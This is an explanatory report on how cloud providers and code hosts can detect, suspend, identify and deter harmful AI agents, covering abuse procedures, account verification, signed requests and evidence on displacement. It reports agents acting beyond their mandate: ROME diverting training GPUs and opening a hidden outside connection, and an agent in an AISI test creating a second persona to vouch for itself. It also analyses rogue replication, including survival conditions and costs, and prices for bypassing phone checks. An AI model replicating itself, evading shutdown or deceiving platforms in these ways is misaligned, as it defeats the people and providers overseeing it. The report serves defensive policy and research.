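4. **Restriction.** If the customer doesn't answer within 24 hours, AWS may block the machines or other resources involved.
5. **Suspension.** AWS may instead suspend the whole account. At Google Cloud, customers group their resources into projects, and suspending a project shuts down everything running in it and locks its users out. Google can also suspend a persistent offender's access to all their projects. The customer can appeal.
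6. **Preservation of evidence.** Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later, although some stored files go sooner. Government authorities that want customer information from AWS have to follow its separate guidelines for law enforcement.

The nine months should give investigators enough time if they know about the case. The greater risk is that the customer destroys the evidence first. Google Cloud tells customers whose credentials have leaked to delete any unauthorised machines. Deleting them stops the intruder, but it also destroys the best record of what the intruder ran, unless somebody copies the disks first. If the intruder was an agent, that record might have included its instructions.

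Providers publish the deadlines they set for customers more often than their own response times.

| Provider | Time to respond | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24 hours | AWS blocks the resources or suspends the account |
| Google Cloud | "Promptly", with no fixed number of hours | Google suspends the project |
| Microsoft, for resellers | 48 hours or the next business day | Microsoft disables the subscription |
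| Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites | 24 hours | The customer risks an interruption of service |

A one-day deadline is reasonable for a customer who has misconfigured a server, but hackerbot-claw began damaging the Trivy project within minutes of stealing its token. Google and Microsoft reserve the right to act immediately in serious cases, so the deadlines matter mainly when the provider doesn't recognise that a case is serious.

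The procedure is also designed for a person to read the notice and write any appeal. An agent that opened the account itself may do both, as the AISI test showed on GitHub. Google's appeal form has questions about what caused the problem, what the customer did about it and whether the behaviour was intentional. A current language model could write plausible answers to all of them.

Providers have good reasons not to suspend every suspicious account immediately. In 2018, Google apologised after abruptly cutting off a company that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants, eWeek reported. Appeals can also be slow. Google has promised to answer them within two business days, but ErikaB, a Google community manager, acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (2026) that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks.

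Where possible, a better first response may be to block a single machine's outgoing connections. This stops the attack, keeps the customer's other services running and leaves the disk intact for investigators. If the block was a mistake, the provider can easily reverse it.

### Quotas on new accounts

Providers also use quotas, which cap how many machines of each type a customer may rent. New accounts at the large clouds usually start with a quota of few or no powerful GPUs and have to request more. This lets the provider examine a customer before supplying expensive hardware, and limits its losses if the customer's card is stolen.

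A cloud provider can enforce quotas without detecting agents, but how much they hinder an agent depends on where its model runs. An agent that uses a model provider's service needs only a small server, which almost any new account can rent. An agent that runs its own large model needs GPUs. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas a cluster of only a few can run it. A quota of a few dozen GPUs would therefore prevent an agent from training such a model but not from running a copy.

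An intruder can avoid both problems by taking over an established account, which may already have a large quota and years of paid bills.

### When the paying customer is the victim

In the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of incidents affecting Google Cloud customers and misconfigurations for 29.4%, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*. Attackers then shifted towards software flaws. In the second half of the year, 44.5% of intrusions came through flaws in software that customers had installed and not updated, and such flaws overtook credentials for the first time, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

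Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), a post by a Google employee, warns against assuming that AI caused the change by finding more flaws, because there could be many other, more mundane explanations.

Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026) highlights the same Google report's finding that compromised identities played a part in 83% of the intrusions Google's investigators examined. The 44.5% describes only the first step into systems on Google Cloud, while the 83% covers cloud and online software services more widely and counts intrusions that involved a compromised identity at any stage. For example, an intruder who enters through a software flaw may steal a password or key once inside.

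Google warns that mining on a customer's project usually follows a compromise of this kind. The customer may still have to pay, because Google holds customers responsible for charges from poorly secured resources. Microsoft may give a reseller a single discretionary credit after a verified account theft. Microsoft's *Nonpayment, fraud, and misuse* sets a deadline 60 days after the first fraudulent use, even if nobody discovers the theft until later.

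Suspending a hijacked account stops the legitimate customer's work as well as the thief's. In a forum post titled *Project Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a customer complained that Google had halted a live service without warning and without saying which credentials were involved, which the customer needed to know to fix the problem. This is one customer's report, but ErikaB also named suspected account hijacking and misuse of keys as common reasons for suspension.

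A stolen account's records look trustworthy, so the best sign of theft is often a change in the account's behaviour. Microsoft has an alert for an unusual increase in a customer's activity. The provider can also notify the real owner, who has every reason to cooperate and can say which machines don't belong there. When an agent has opened an account for itself, the provider has no such owner to ask.

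### An agent that keeps itself running

The hardest case for cloud providers is an agent that rents or takes over computers to keep itself running after its operator loses control of it or abandons it. Researchers call the abilities this requires autonomous replication and adaptation.

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, analysed this threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". Barnett cites the analysis in saying that future AI systems could acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

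To shut down an agent with copies at several providers, the providers would have to find every copy. Suppose there are 100 copies and providers independently find each one with 95% probability. The chance that they find them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and on average they would miss five. In practice, the chance may be higher if the copies share payment details that expose them all at once, or lower if some run on providers that hardly look.

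Let d be the share of copies that providers remove each month and g the number of new copies that each survivor then adds. The number of copies grows if

(1 − d) × (1 + g) > 1

If providers remove 20% of an agent's copies each month, the number of copies grows if each survivor adds more than a quarter of a copy on average. If they remove 95%, each survivor has to add more than 19. Cloud providers could therefore keep a replicating agent rare even if they never eliminated it.

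The cost of each copy then matters a lot. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. A common type of rented server has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a model this size would need two servers unless somebody compressed it. At an assumed $2 an hour for each GPU, the 16 GPUs would cost about $23,000 a month. Each survivor would have to earn or steal over $430,000 a month to run nineteen new copies. A smaller model would be much cheaper to run, but probably worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

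An agent that used a model provider's service instead of running a model itself would need only cheap servers, but the provider could stop all its copies by refusing their requests. Rogue replication is therefore mainly a concern for models whose weights are public or stolen.

Barnett thinks shutting down a dangerous model that could replicate in this way might be extraordinarily difficult. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but thinks even these might fail. Barnett also accepts that an agent might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, in which case suspending the copies that providers find may be enough. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, and the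 paper recommends preparing for severe risks before the evidence is clear.

### How close agents have come

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and staying there. Some tasks involve simplified versions of buying a server from a cloud provider or passing a know-your-customer check, which verifies a customer's identity.

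The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping their access. The institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete many steps in a row without anybody noticing. For example, if each of four stages worked 60% of the time, all four would work about 13% of the time, although an agent could retry some failed steps.

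Models have since improved at the later stages, so AISI's 2025 results are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model copied itself across four machines on three continents. The researchers expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that replicate. But to survive, an agent would also have to pay for each machine, or hold on to a stolen one, while the provider and the machine's owner tried to remove it.

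Payment could be an autonomous agent's weakest point. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines whether an agent could support itself financially, points out that agents have no legal identity, so they would struggle to use ordinary banks. They would depend on sellers of computing power and AI models that accept cryptocurrency. They would also need a steady income, and each new copy would have to earn its own or share the original's.

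ROME is the closest publicly documented case of an agent diverting cloud computing for an unauthorised purpose of its own. It used GPUs that its developers had provided for training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. But Alibaba's researchers did not report that it copied itself or tried to survive a shutdown.

An agent inside an AI company might not need a cloud account, since it could try to use the company's own computers. METR examined this risk in a 2026 report, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*.

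### Large clouds, small hosts and private machines

Barnett observes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. A few providers could therefore deny an agent access to most of it. But a replicating agent wouldn't need that much, and Barnett warns that the number of AI chips outside these data centres is growing quickly.

| Where the agent runs | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
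|---|---|---|
| A large cloud | The provider's abuse team | Finding one harmful server among millions of ordinary ones |
| A small hosting company | The company's staff | They may have little time or software for monitoring |
| GPUs rented through a marketplace | The marketplace or the machine's owner | Each may know only part of what the customer is doing |
| A machine the operator owns | The operator | No provider has a contract that covers the machine's use |
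| A stolen machine | Its owner, or the company hosting it | Neither may know that the agent is there |

Some small hosts know their customers personally and would notice a strange server quickly. Others can't afford a team to look for abuse, so they depend on complaints.

Responsibility can also pass through several companies. Microsoft makes its resellers pay for any fraud and expects them to monitor their own customers. Cloudflare often stands between a website and the company hosting it, and it forwards complaints to the host if the customer hasn't provided a contact for them. Each step adds delay, and each company may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

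No cloud provider can intervene on a privately owned machine. The internet service provider can disconnect the machine, but it sees only network traffic. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large clouds instead. This would make abuse easier to stop, but it would also make universities and small companies more dependent on a few providers whose mistakes can already shut a business down for weeks. It would not affect chips people already own.

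### Missing evidence about detected agents

No large cloud provider appears to have published a count of the agents it has caught. Google's threat reports mainly group intrusions by how the intruder got in, such as through weak credentials or software flaws. An agent and a person with a script can get in the same way, so these statistics don't distinguish between them. Complaints have the same limitation. Microsoft's *Abuse Report* portal sorts them by type of attack, such as password guessing or flooding a service with traffic, and victims usually can't tell what kind of software attacked them.

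There also appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent that paid for its own cloud servers over a long period without a person's help. This is only weak evidence that no such agent exists, because a provider would have little reason to investigate an agent that paid its bills and attacked nobody.

Providers could fill part of this gap with information they already collect. Google asks every customer who appeals a suspension what caused the problem and whether it was intentional. It could also ask whether an AI agent was involved and publish the totals. Some customers would lie or not know, and an agent that had opened its own account might answer for itself. But many businesses would have little reason to hide that their agent had malfunctioned, and their answers would give a first estimate of how often this happens.

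## Can every account and agent be tied to a person who answers for it?

Suspending a harmful agent's account achieves little if the operator can open another the same day. Suspensions would be more effective if every account belonged to a known person whom the platform could warn, ban or report to the police. Many online services attempt a weak version of this by texting a code to each new user's phone, but an industry sells ways to get past the check. Its prices roughly indicate how much protection the check gives.

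### The price of a fake verification

In December 2025, researchers launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of getting a fake account through phone checks on more than 500 platforms, in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes how they built it. Sellers of these verifications run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of phone SIM cards and receive the codes that platforms send. The researchers identified 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate the index from four of those ten at a time. They also record how many verifications each seller has in stock.

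In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, which the researchers attribute to SIM prices and photo ID rules. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Prices also varied by service. The global average was $0.08 for Meta and Shopify, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Most of these prices are low because a seller can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms.

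The advertised price understates the cost because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both sellers charged ten cents per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about 48 cents with the first and 11 cents with the second. Much of the difference arises because many platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like an ordinary customer's.

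The trade in fake accounts is much older than the index. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). In the months they were active, the sellers appeared to have registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) found that sellers of Google accounts were getting past phone checks with free internet phone numbers. Prices fell by 30–40%, until Google began penalising verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. A platform can raise the price of a fake account if it keeps watching how sellers get their phone numbers.

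GitHub's terms require only an email address, so the Cambridge prices suggest how much a phone check might add to the cost of a fake account there. A cryptocurrency miner who makes two cents a month from each free account would need five months to recover the cost of a ten-cent verification, and few accounts would survive that long. Even the Japanese price is trivial for an operator trying to steal an access token like the one hackerbot-claw took from Trivy.

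### Four ways to vouch for an agent or its operator

Researchers and companies have proposed stronger links between accounts, agents and people. The proposals differ in who vouches and how much the platform learns.

| Proposal | Who vouches | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Usually the company that deploys the agent | Which agent is acting, with details such as its model and operator |
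| Authenticated delegation | The operator, through a sign-in service | Who authorised the agent, and to do what |
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | The service that sends the requests | Which web address publishes the key that signed the request |
| Personhood credential | An issuer that checks each person once | That a real person holds the account, without the person's name |

**Agent identifiers** work somewhat like aircraft registration numbers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with that instance can look up information about it. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), calls this information an "agent card". A card could resemble a record in the prototype registry from *AICID* (2026), which is designed for AI systems that do scientific research. Each record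 contains at least an identifier, the agent's name and type, its underlying model and version, its human operator, and links to its published work.

On a code host, an identifier for each agent would be most useful when one account runs many agents. If one started attacking other projects, GitHub could stop it and leave the rest of the account working. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets a user close one program without shutting down the computer. But the paper warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users. The record of who operates an agent is also only as reliable as whoever checked it.

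**Authenticated delegation** adds proof that a particular person gave the agent its job. South and colleagues propose it in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent presents digitally signed tokens identifying the person and the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and lists what the agent may do. The platform checks the signatures and compares each request with the list.

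Suppose the maintainer of the date library authorises an agent to change only that library, and only until midnight. If the agent tries to change another project, a platform that checks delegations will refuse the request and have a record of who set the limits. But if the agent finds someone else's ordinary access token in a settings file, it can use that token to get in unless the platform requires a delegation for every agent's request.

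South and colleagues also distinguish a local identifier, which is unique within one service, from a global one that works across the internet. A GitHub username is local. To follow an agent from one company to the next, such as the one that fixed the date library, investigators would need a global identifier or a way to match the local ones.

**Personhood credentials** address the separate problem of one person posing as many. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, confirm once that somebody is a real person who has not already enrolled. The person then stores a credential on their own device. To open an account, they use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The platform learns that the credential is valid and receives a pseudonym. Each person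 keeps the same pseudonym on that platform but has a different one elsewhere, so the platform can enforce a ban but can't work with other sites to track what the person does.

In the AISI test, such a credential would have seriously hindered the agent that created a second persona to vouch for its first. But a credential doesn't show who is using the account after sign-up. Its holder may hand the account to an agent, lend the credential to a friend or sell access to it. If platforms relied on personhood credentials, the price of a fake account would depend on what people charged to rent out their credentials, which would probably be far more than ten cents.

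The platform also can't use a credential to find out whom to contact when something goes wrong, because the credential is designed to keep the holder's identity private. Limiting each person to one account is a separate aim from finding the person responsible for an account, and a design that does the first well may make the second impossible.

### One signed request, from key to verification

Web Bot Auth is the proposal with the most detailed technical specification. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for any automated program to sign its web requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

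Suppose a company that runs coding agents has the website agents.example, and one of its agents is about to open a pull request on a code host.

1. **The company makes a key pair.** It keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key in a file at a standard address on agents.example.
2. **The agent's software writes a short text, m.** At a minimum, the text includes the code host's web address, the address where the company publishes its keys, the times when the signature starts and expires, a fingerprint of the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth".
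3. **The software signs the text.** It calculates a signature, σ = Sign(private key, m), and adds three lines to the request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the company's keys.
4. **The code host finds the public key.** Anyone could have written "agents.example" in the request, so at this point the name is only a claim. The code host downloads the key file from that address, or uses a saved copy, and picks the key with the matching fingerprint.
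5. **The code host checks the signature.** It rebuilds m from the request it received and calculates Verify(public key, m, σ). The check succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that text. If the text has changed or the signature has expired, the check fails.
6. **The code host decides what to do.** It can now log, limit or block requests by the address of the keys, much as websites already do with network addresses.

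An August version of the draft, also by Meunier and Major, advises websites to classify a request as "unverified", separate from success or failure, if they can't download the key file. The company's server may just be down.

This is a clear improvement on the labels most bots use now. A program normally identifies itself in a line called the user agent, where anyone can type "GPTBot". Network addresses are harder to fake, but a company that rents cloud servers shares its provider's addresses with many other customers.

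### What a valid signature proves

In the example, the signature proves that whoever signed the text holds one of the keys published at agents.example. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the request is harmless or whether the agent has permission to make it. Meunier and Major leave those judgements to the website.

In the simplest version, the signature covers the code host's address but not the request's contents, so somebody who copied it could attach it to any other request to that host until it expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in its sample request lasts 11,111 seconds, or about three hours. A signer can also cover the type of request, the exact page and a fingerprint of the contents, but the draft makes these optional, partly because most automated traffic only downloads pages. The contents matter much more on a code host, where they may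 include the code of a pull request, so a code host would be wise to require all three for any request that changes a project.

Even a signature that covers every byte doesn't show what the sender intends. If AISI had signed everything its agents sent in July, GitHub could have verified that the pull request to myNetwork came from AISI's systems, but the pull request would still have contained malware. Signing would have helped later, when GitHub suspended one of the agents' accounts, because GitHub could have contacted AISI directly, perhaps before AISI's own alert.

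Attackers have already published malware with valid signatures. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured CI workflow to publish malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript components. According to Corgea (2026), a security company, the packages carried valid cryptographic provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because TanStack's own build system had produced the packages.

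Thieves can also steal a signing key, and the draft has no way to cancel one immediately. The company has to remove the public key from its file and wait for websites to replace their saved copies. The sample file in the August version lets websites keep a copy for a day, so they could accept a thief's requests for up to a day after the company removed the key.

### How far standards and adoption have come

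The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The group was due to finish a specification by April 2026, according to the IETF's published timetable. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, according to the history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The standard is therefore late, and its details may still change.

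Some organisations have started using signatures without waiting for the final standard. Meunier and Major note that existing deployments still use a format from an earlier version of the draft. A signature solves most of the problem for a website that wants to know whether a visitor is the crawler it claims to be.

Web Bot Auth would add less at a code host, because GitHub can already identify the acting account from its access token. A signature would add the name of the service that sent the request, which would help GitHub distinguish a hosted agent's work from the developer's own. But Web Bot Auth covers only web requests, and developers often upload code over SSH, a separate type of connection. An agent running on a developer's laptop may also have no company behind it to publish a key. GitHub's terms don't require agents to identify themselves, so signing is voluntary there for now.

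Payment companies have gone further towards proving what a person authorised. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three systems, from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's, the user's approval is a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of one transaction, so nobody can apply it to a different purchase. The paper proposes a stricter design for companies. Before an agent acts, software checks a current record of what the company allows the agent to do, reserves the amount from the agent's spending limit, and issues a credential that works only once.

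A code host could borrow that idea for its riskiest actions. A maintainer might approve the release of version 2.1 of the date library, with a fingerprint of the exact files, and the agent could then publish only those files. Requiring approval for each of the hundreds of small steps in an agent's ordinary work would be too slow, but few projects publish so often that approving each release would be a burden.

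### Know-your-customer rules for clouds

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and on 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for US cloud providers, which would have had to run identification programmes for foreign customers. The duty would also have covered foreign resellers of US cloud services, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The aim was to stop foreign attackers from using US clouds against the United States, including by training large AI models.

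The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025. Even if finalized, the rule would have covered only foreign customers, so an American operator could have rented servers as before.

Washington has since concentrated on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips, but since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such rentals. The House passed it in January 2026, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that it was awaiting a Senate vote. The bill doesn't itself require identity checks, but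 Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advised companies that they would need more customer verification to comply.

The department then acted under its existing powers. It announced an interim rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

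A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A data centre that wants these chips will therefore have to know who its largest customers are and who owns them.

The rule will do little to identify the operators of harmful agents. A law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power that US export rules use. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running a copy of one of the largest open models takes only 16, and an agent that uses a model provider's service needs none of its own.

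Identity checks for every customer who rents a small server would cover these operators, but also millions of people who run personal websites and student projects. The checks might still be worthwhile for customers who rent enough GPUs to run a large model, since there are far fewer of them.

### Objections and replies

Many developers contribute under pseudonyms, and GitHub allows it. Some work on software that their governments dislike, and others don't want an employer to see what they do at weekends. If GitHub demanded a legal name from everyone, it would lose some of these people and hold a list of names that hackers and governments would want.

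Web Bot Auth partly avoids this problem. The August version of Meunier and Major's draft forbids tying a signing key to a specific person, and suggests that keys represent a company or role, such as "news-aggregator-bot". A code host would then know which service sent a request, and the service might know its customer. Investigators with good reason could trace a request through the service to the customer, while the code host and the public saw only a pseudonym. This works when a company runs the agent and keeps proper records, but not when operators run their own agents and publish their own keys.

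Surveillance is a harder problem, because an identifier that works on every site also allows an agent to be tracked across them. If an agent books travel, reads medical websites and fixes code for the same person, sites that shared their logs could learn a lot about that person. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a website to admit wanted bots and limit how much they do without linking any request to a specific sender. That would suit a news site that wants to slow down crawlers, but it would suit a code host less well, because the host needs to know who sent what after an attack.

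Any check also excludes some honest people. GitLab's card check, for example, excluded new users who had no card. Phone checks have a similar flaw, because anything that raises the price of SIM cards for sellers of fake accounts raises it for everyone else in the country. Signing requests takes a web address and some technical skill, which a company can supply more easily than a teenager with one agent. Platforms can reduce the harm by accepting several kinds of proof and by asking for more proof only when an account tries to do something risky.

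Operators who intend harm can opt out of any voluntary scheme by sending unsigned requests. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature isn't evidence that the sender is a bot, a person or somebody with something to hide. An operator can also sign requests honestly, get blocked, and start again with a new web address. The draft includes nothing to prevent this, because it is meant to help honest programs prove that they are the same ones as before.

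GitHub could not easily refuse unsigned requests from agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service which deals only with agents can demand identification more easily than one that also serves other users and software, as GitHub does. GitHub would first have to detect which requests came from agents, and the published detectors are poor at finding agents that carry no mark. If it required signatures from everyone instead, it would break millions of ordinary scripts.

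Rewards are more promising than a ban. GitHub could give higher rate limits to agents that sign their requests and name an operator, and limit everyone else to what a person needs. An anonymous newcomer could still offer a bug fix, but operators who wanted to send thousands of requests an hour would have a reason to identify themselves. This would not stop an attacker who needs only one account and one pull request.

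### When the account belongs to somebody else

Sign-up checks cannot stop attackers from using stolen accounts, as a large attack on GitHub showed in November 2026. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about 13 per account. Aikido, a security company that investigated the attack, did not say how the attackers got the accounts.

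The pull requests, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", were harmless in themselves, but the attackers used them to find out which projects each account could change. More than 10,000 of the pull requests were in repositories that the account could access but did not own. Where the attackers found they could make changes, they added a script to the project's CI workflows or to the steps that run when somebody installs its components. The script searched for access tokens, cloud keys and other secrets.

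At least 1,835 repositories ran the script and lost credentials. The attackers then reversed their changes and deleted the workflow logs, sometimes within a minute.

TechRadar doesn't report whether AI agents took part, but an agent could use a stolen account just as a person could. Each account had presumably passed GitHub's checks when its owner opened it. Even if GitHub had required a phone number, a passport or a personhood credential, the owners could have supplied it, and the attackers would then have taken over verified accounts. Tracing the accounts to their owners would have identified 4,837 victims rather than the attackers. The cloud keys create the same problem at AWS, Microsoft and Google, because they give access to other customers' accounts there.

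Stolen access is also common in smaller attacks. Datadog Security Labs tracked a campaign in late December 2025 and early January 2026 that used tokens from real GitHub users. People lose tokens when they accidentally post them in public or get malware on their computers, and checking their identity more carefully would not prevent either.

Controls that apply after sign-up are more likely to help. The attackers used the same title and the same branch name, "wfx-docs", across tens of thousands of repositories, and SynchroTrap was built to find this sort of coordination on Facebook. GitHub could also ask an account's owner to confirm on a second device before anyone changes a CI workflow. That would interrupt some legitimate agents, but most projects rarely change their workflows. Delegation would help too, if it replaced broad tokens. A thief with the ordinary token of the date library's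 maintainer may be able to change every project the maintainer works on. If the thief had instead stolen an agent's permission to edit the library until midnight, they could damage only that project for a few hours.

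## Does blocking agents at the platform stop misuse or move it elsewhere?

When a platform closes an agent's account, the operator may give up or may continue with another account, service or method. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement, and the value of enforcement depends largely on how often it happens.

A service is an effective chokepoint against some kind of misuse if four conditions hold:

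- The misuse depends on the service.
- Substitutes are poor, because they are scarce, expensive or slow to switch to.
- The misuse is visible there, so the company can distinguish it from ordinary use.
- The company can act before the harm happens.

A weakness in any one of these undoes strength in the others. Let d be the share of the misuse that passes through the service, v the share of this that the company recognises, e the share of recognised cases that it stops early enough, and s the share of stopped cases that succeed somewhere else. The company then prevents this share of the misuse:

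d × v × e × (1 − s)

If d is 90% and the other three are each 50%, the company prevents only about 11%. Lowering s to 25% would raise that to about 17%. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI agents, but researchers have measured what happened after companies and police cut off spammers and sellers of online attacks. Their results are most useful for understanding s, which tends to rise as people find replacements.

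### McColo and the return of spam

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Complaints about them had achieved little. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing the findings of a Washington Post investigation.

When McColo was shut down, six major botnets controlled from its servers stopped sending spam almost at once. Clayton (2009) confirmed the drop in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, using seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. McColo later got back online for a few hours and its bots started sending spam again, which is unusually good evidence that the shutdown caused the drop.

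The drop in spam lasted about four months. Hines (2009), in *Google*, cited Google's email security division as reporting that spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March. DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, also found that the volume had recovered, although there were fewer spammers. The shutdown may still have had a lasting effect, since spam had been growing for years and might otherwise have been higher by March.

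A similar shutdown the next year achieved less. Real Host, a provider in Latvia, went offline on 1 August 2009, and spam fell by 38%. Spam was back to normal within days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009). The spammers may have learned from the McColo shutdown to keep spare servers, but the comparison is rough because different botnets were involved.

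Clayton's data also suggest that the fall in volume overstated the benefit. Before the shutdown, one of the British provider's filters rejected up to 900,000 emails a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000, so much of the spam that disappeared would never have reached anyone. A code host that counts closed accounts could overstate the benefit in the same way, because the accounts that are easiest to find may be doing the least damage.

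### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and traced the companies behind shops selling medicines, replica watches and bags, and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the payments.

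| Resource | Share held by the largest supplier | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% of spam-advertised domains | Often under $1, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web server | Just over 10% of web hosting | From about $30 a month, with thousands of hosts to choose from |
| Bank account for card payments | Over 60% of payments | At least five days, often longer, and few banks were willing |

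Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised through spam. The 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks, and three of these handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Over another four months of orders, many sellers kept the same bank. Most of the others moved to a different bank in the original group, and only one new bank appeared.

Market share can be a misleading measure of how much misuse a company can stop by blocking it. One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the spammers' domain names, but a spammer could move to another registrar for less than a dollar. Likewise, GitHub's dominance helps it stop misuse only to the extent that an agent's operator would lose something by leaving.

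Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. They argued that the American banks could update the blacklist faster than a spammer could open a new account. Their study identified this bottleneck but did not test the effect of blocking it. The bottleneck existed because spammers needed to collect money from ordinary cardholders, whereas an agent that steals access tokens has no customers to charge. The agent may need to buy server time, but paying a bill is much easier than getting a bank to accept card payments for it.

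### Police action against sellers of attacks

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A monthly subscription typically costs $10 to $20. In *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They counted attacks using decoy servers that attackers unwittingly recruited and the running totals that booters advertised. They compared the weekly counts with a statistical model that accounted for growth and seasonal changes, since attacks rise during school holidays.

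| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the makers of the Mirai botnet, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

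Displacement was visible in the booters' own totals after the FBI closed two of the three large booters that had dominated the market. The remaining one held about 60% of the market as it recovered. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

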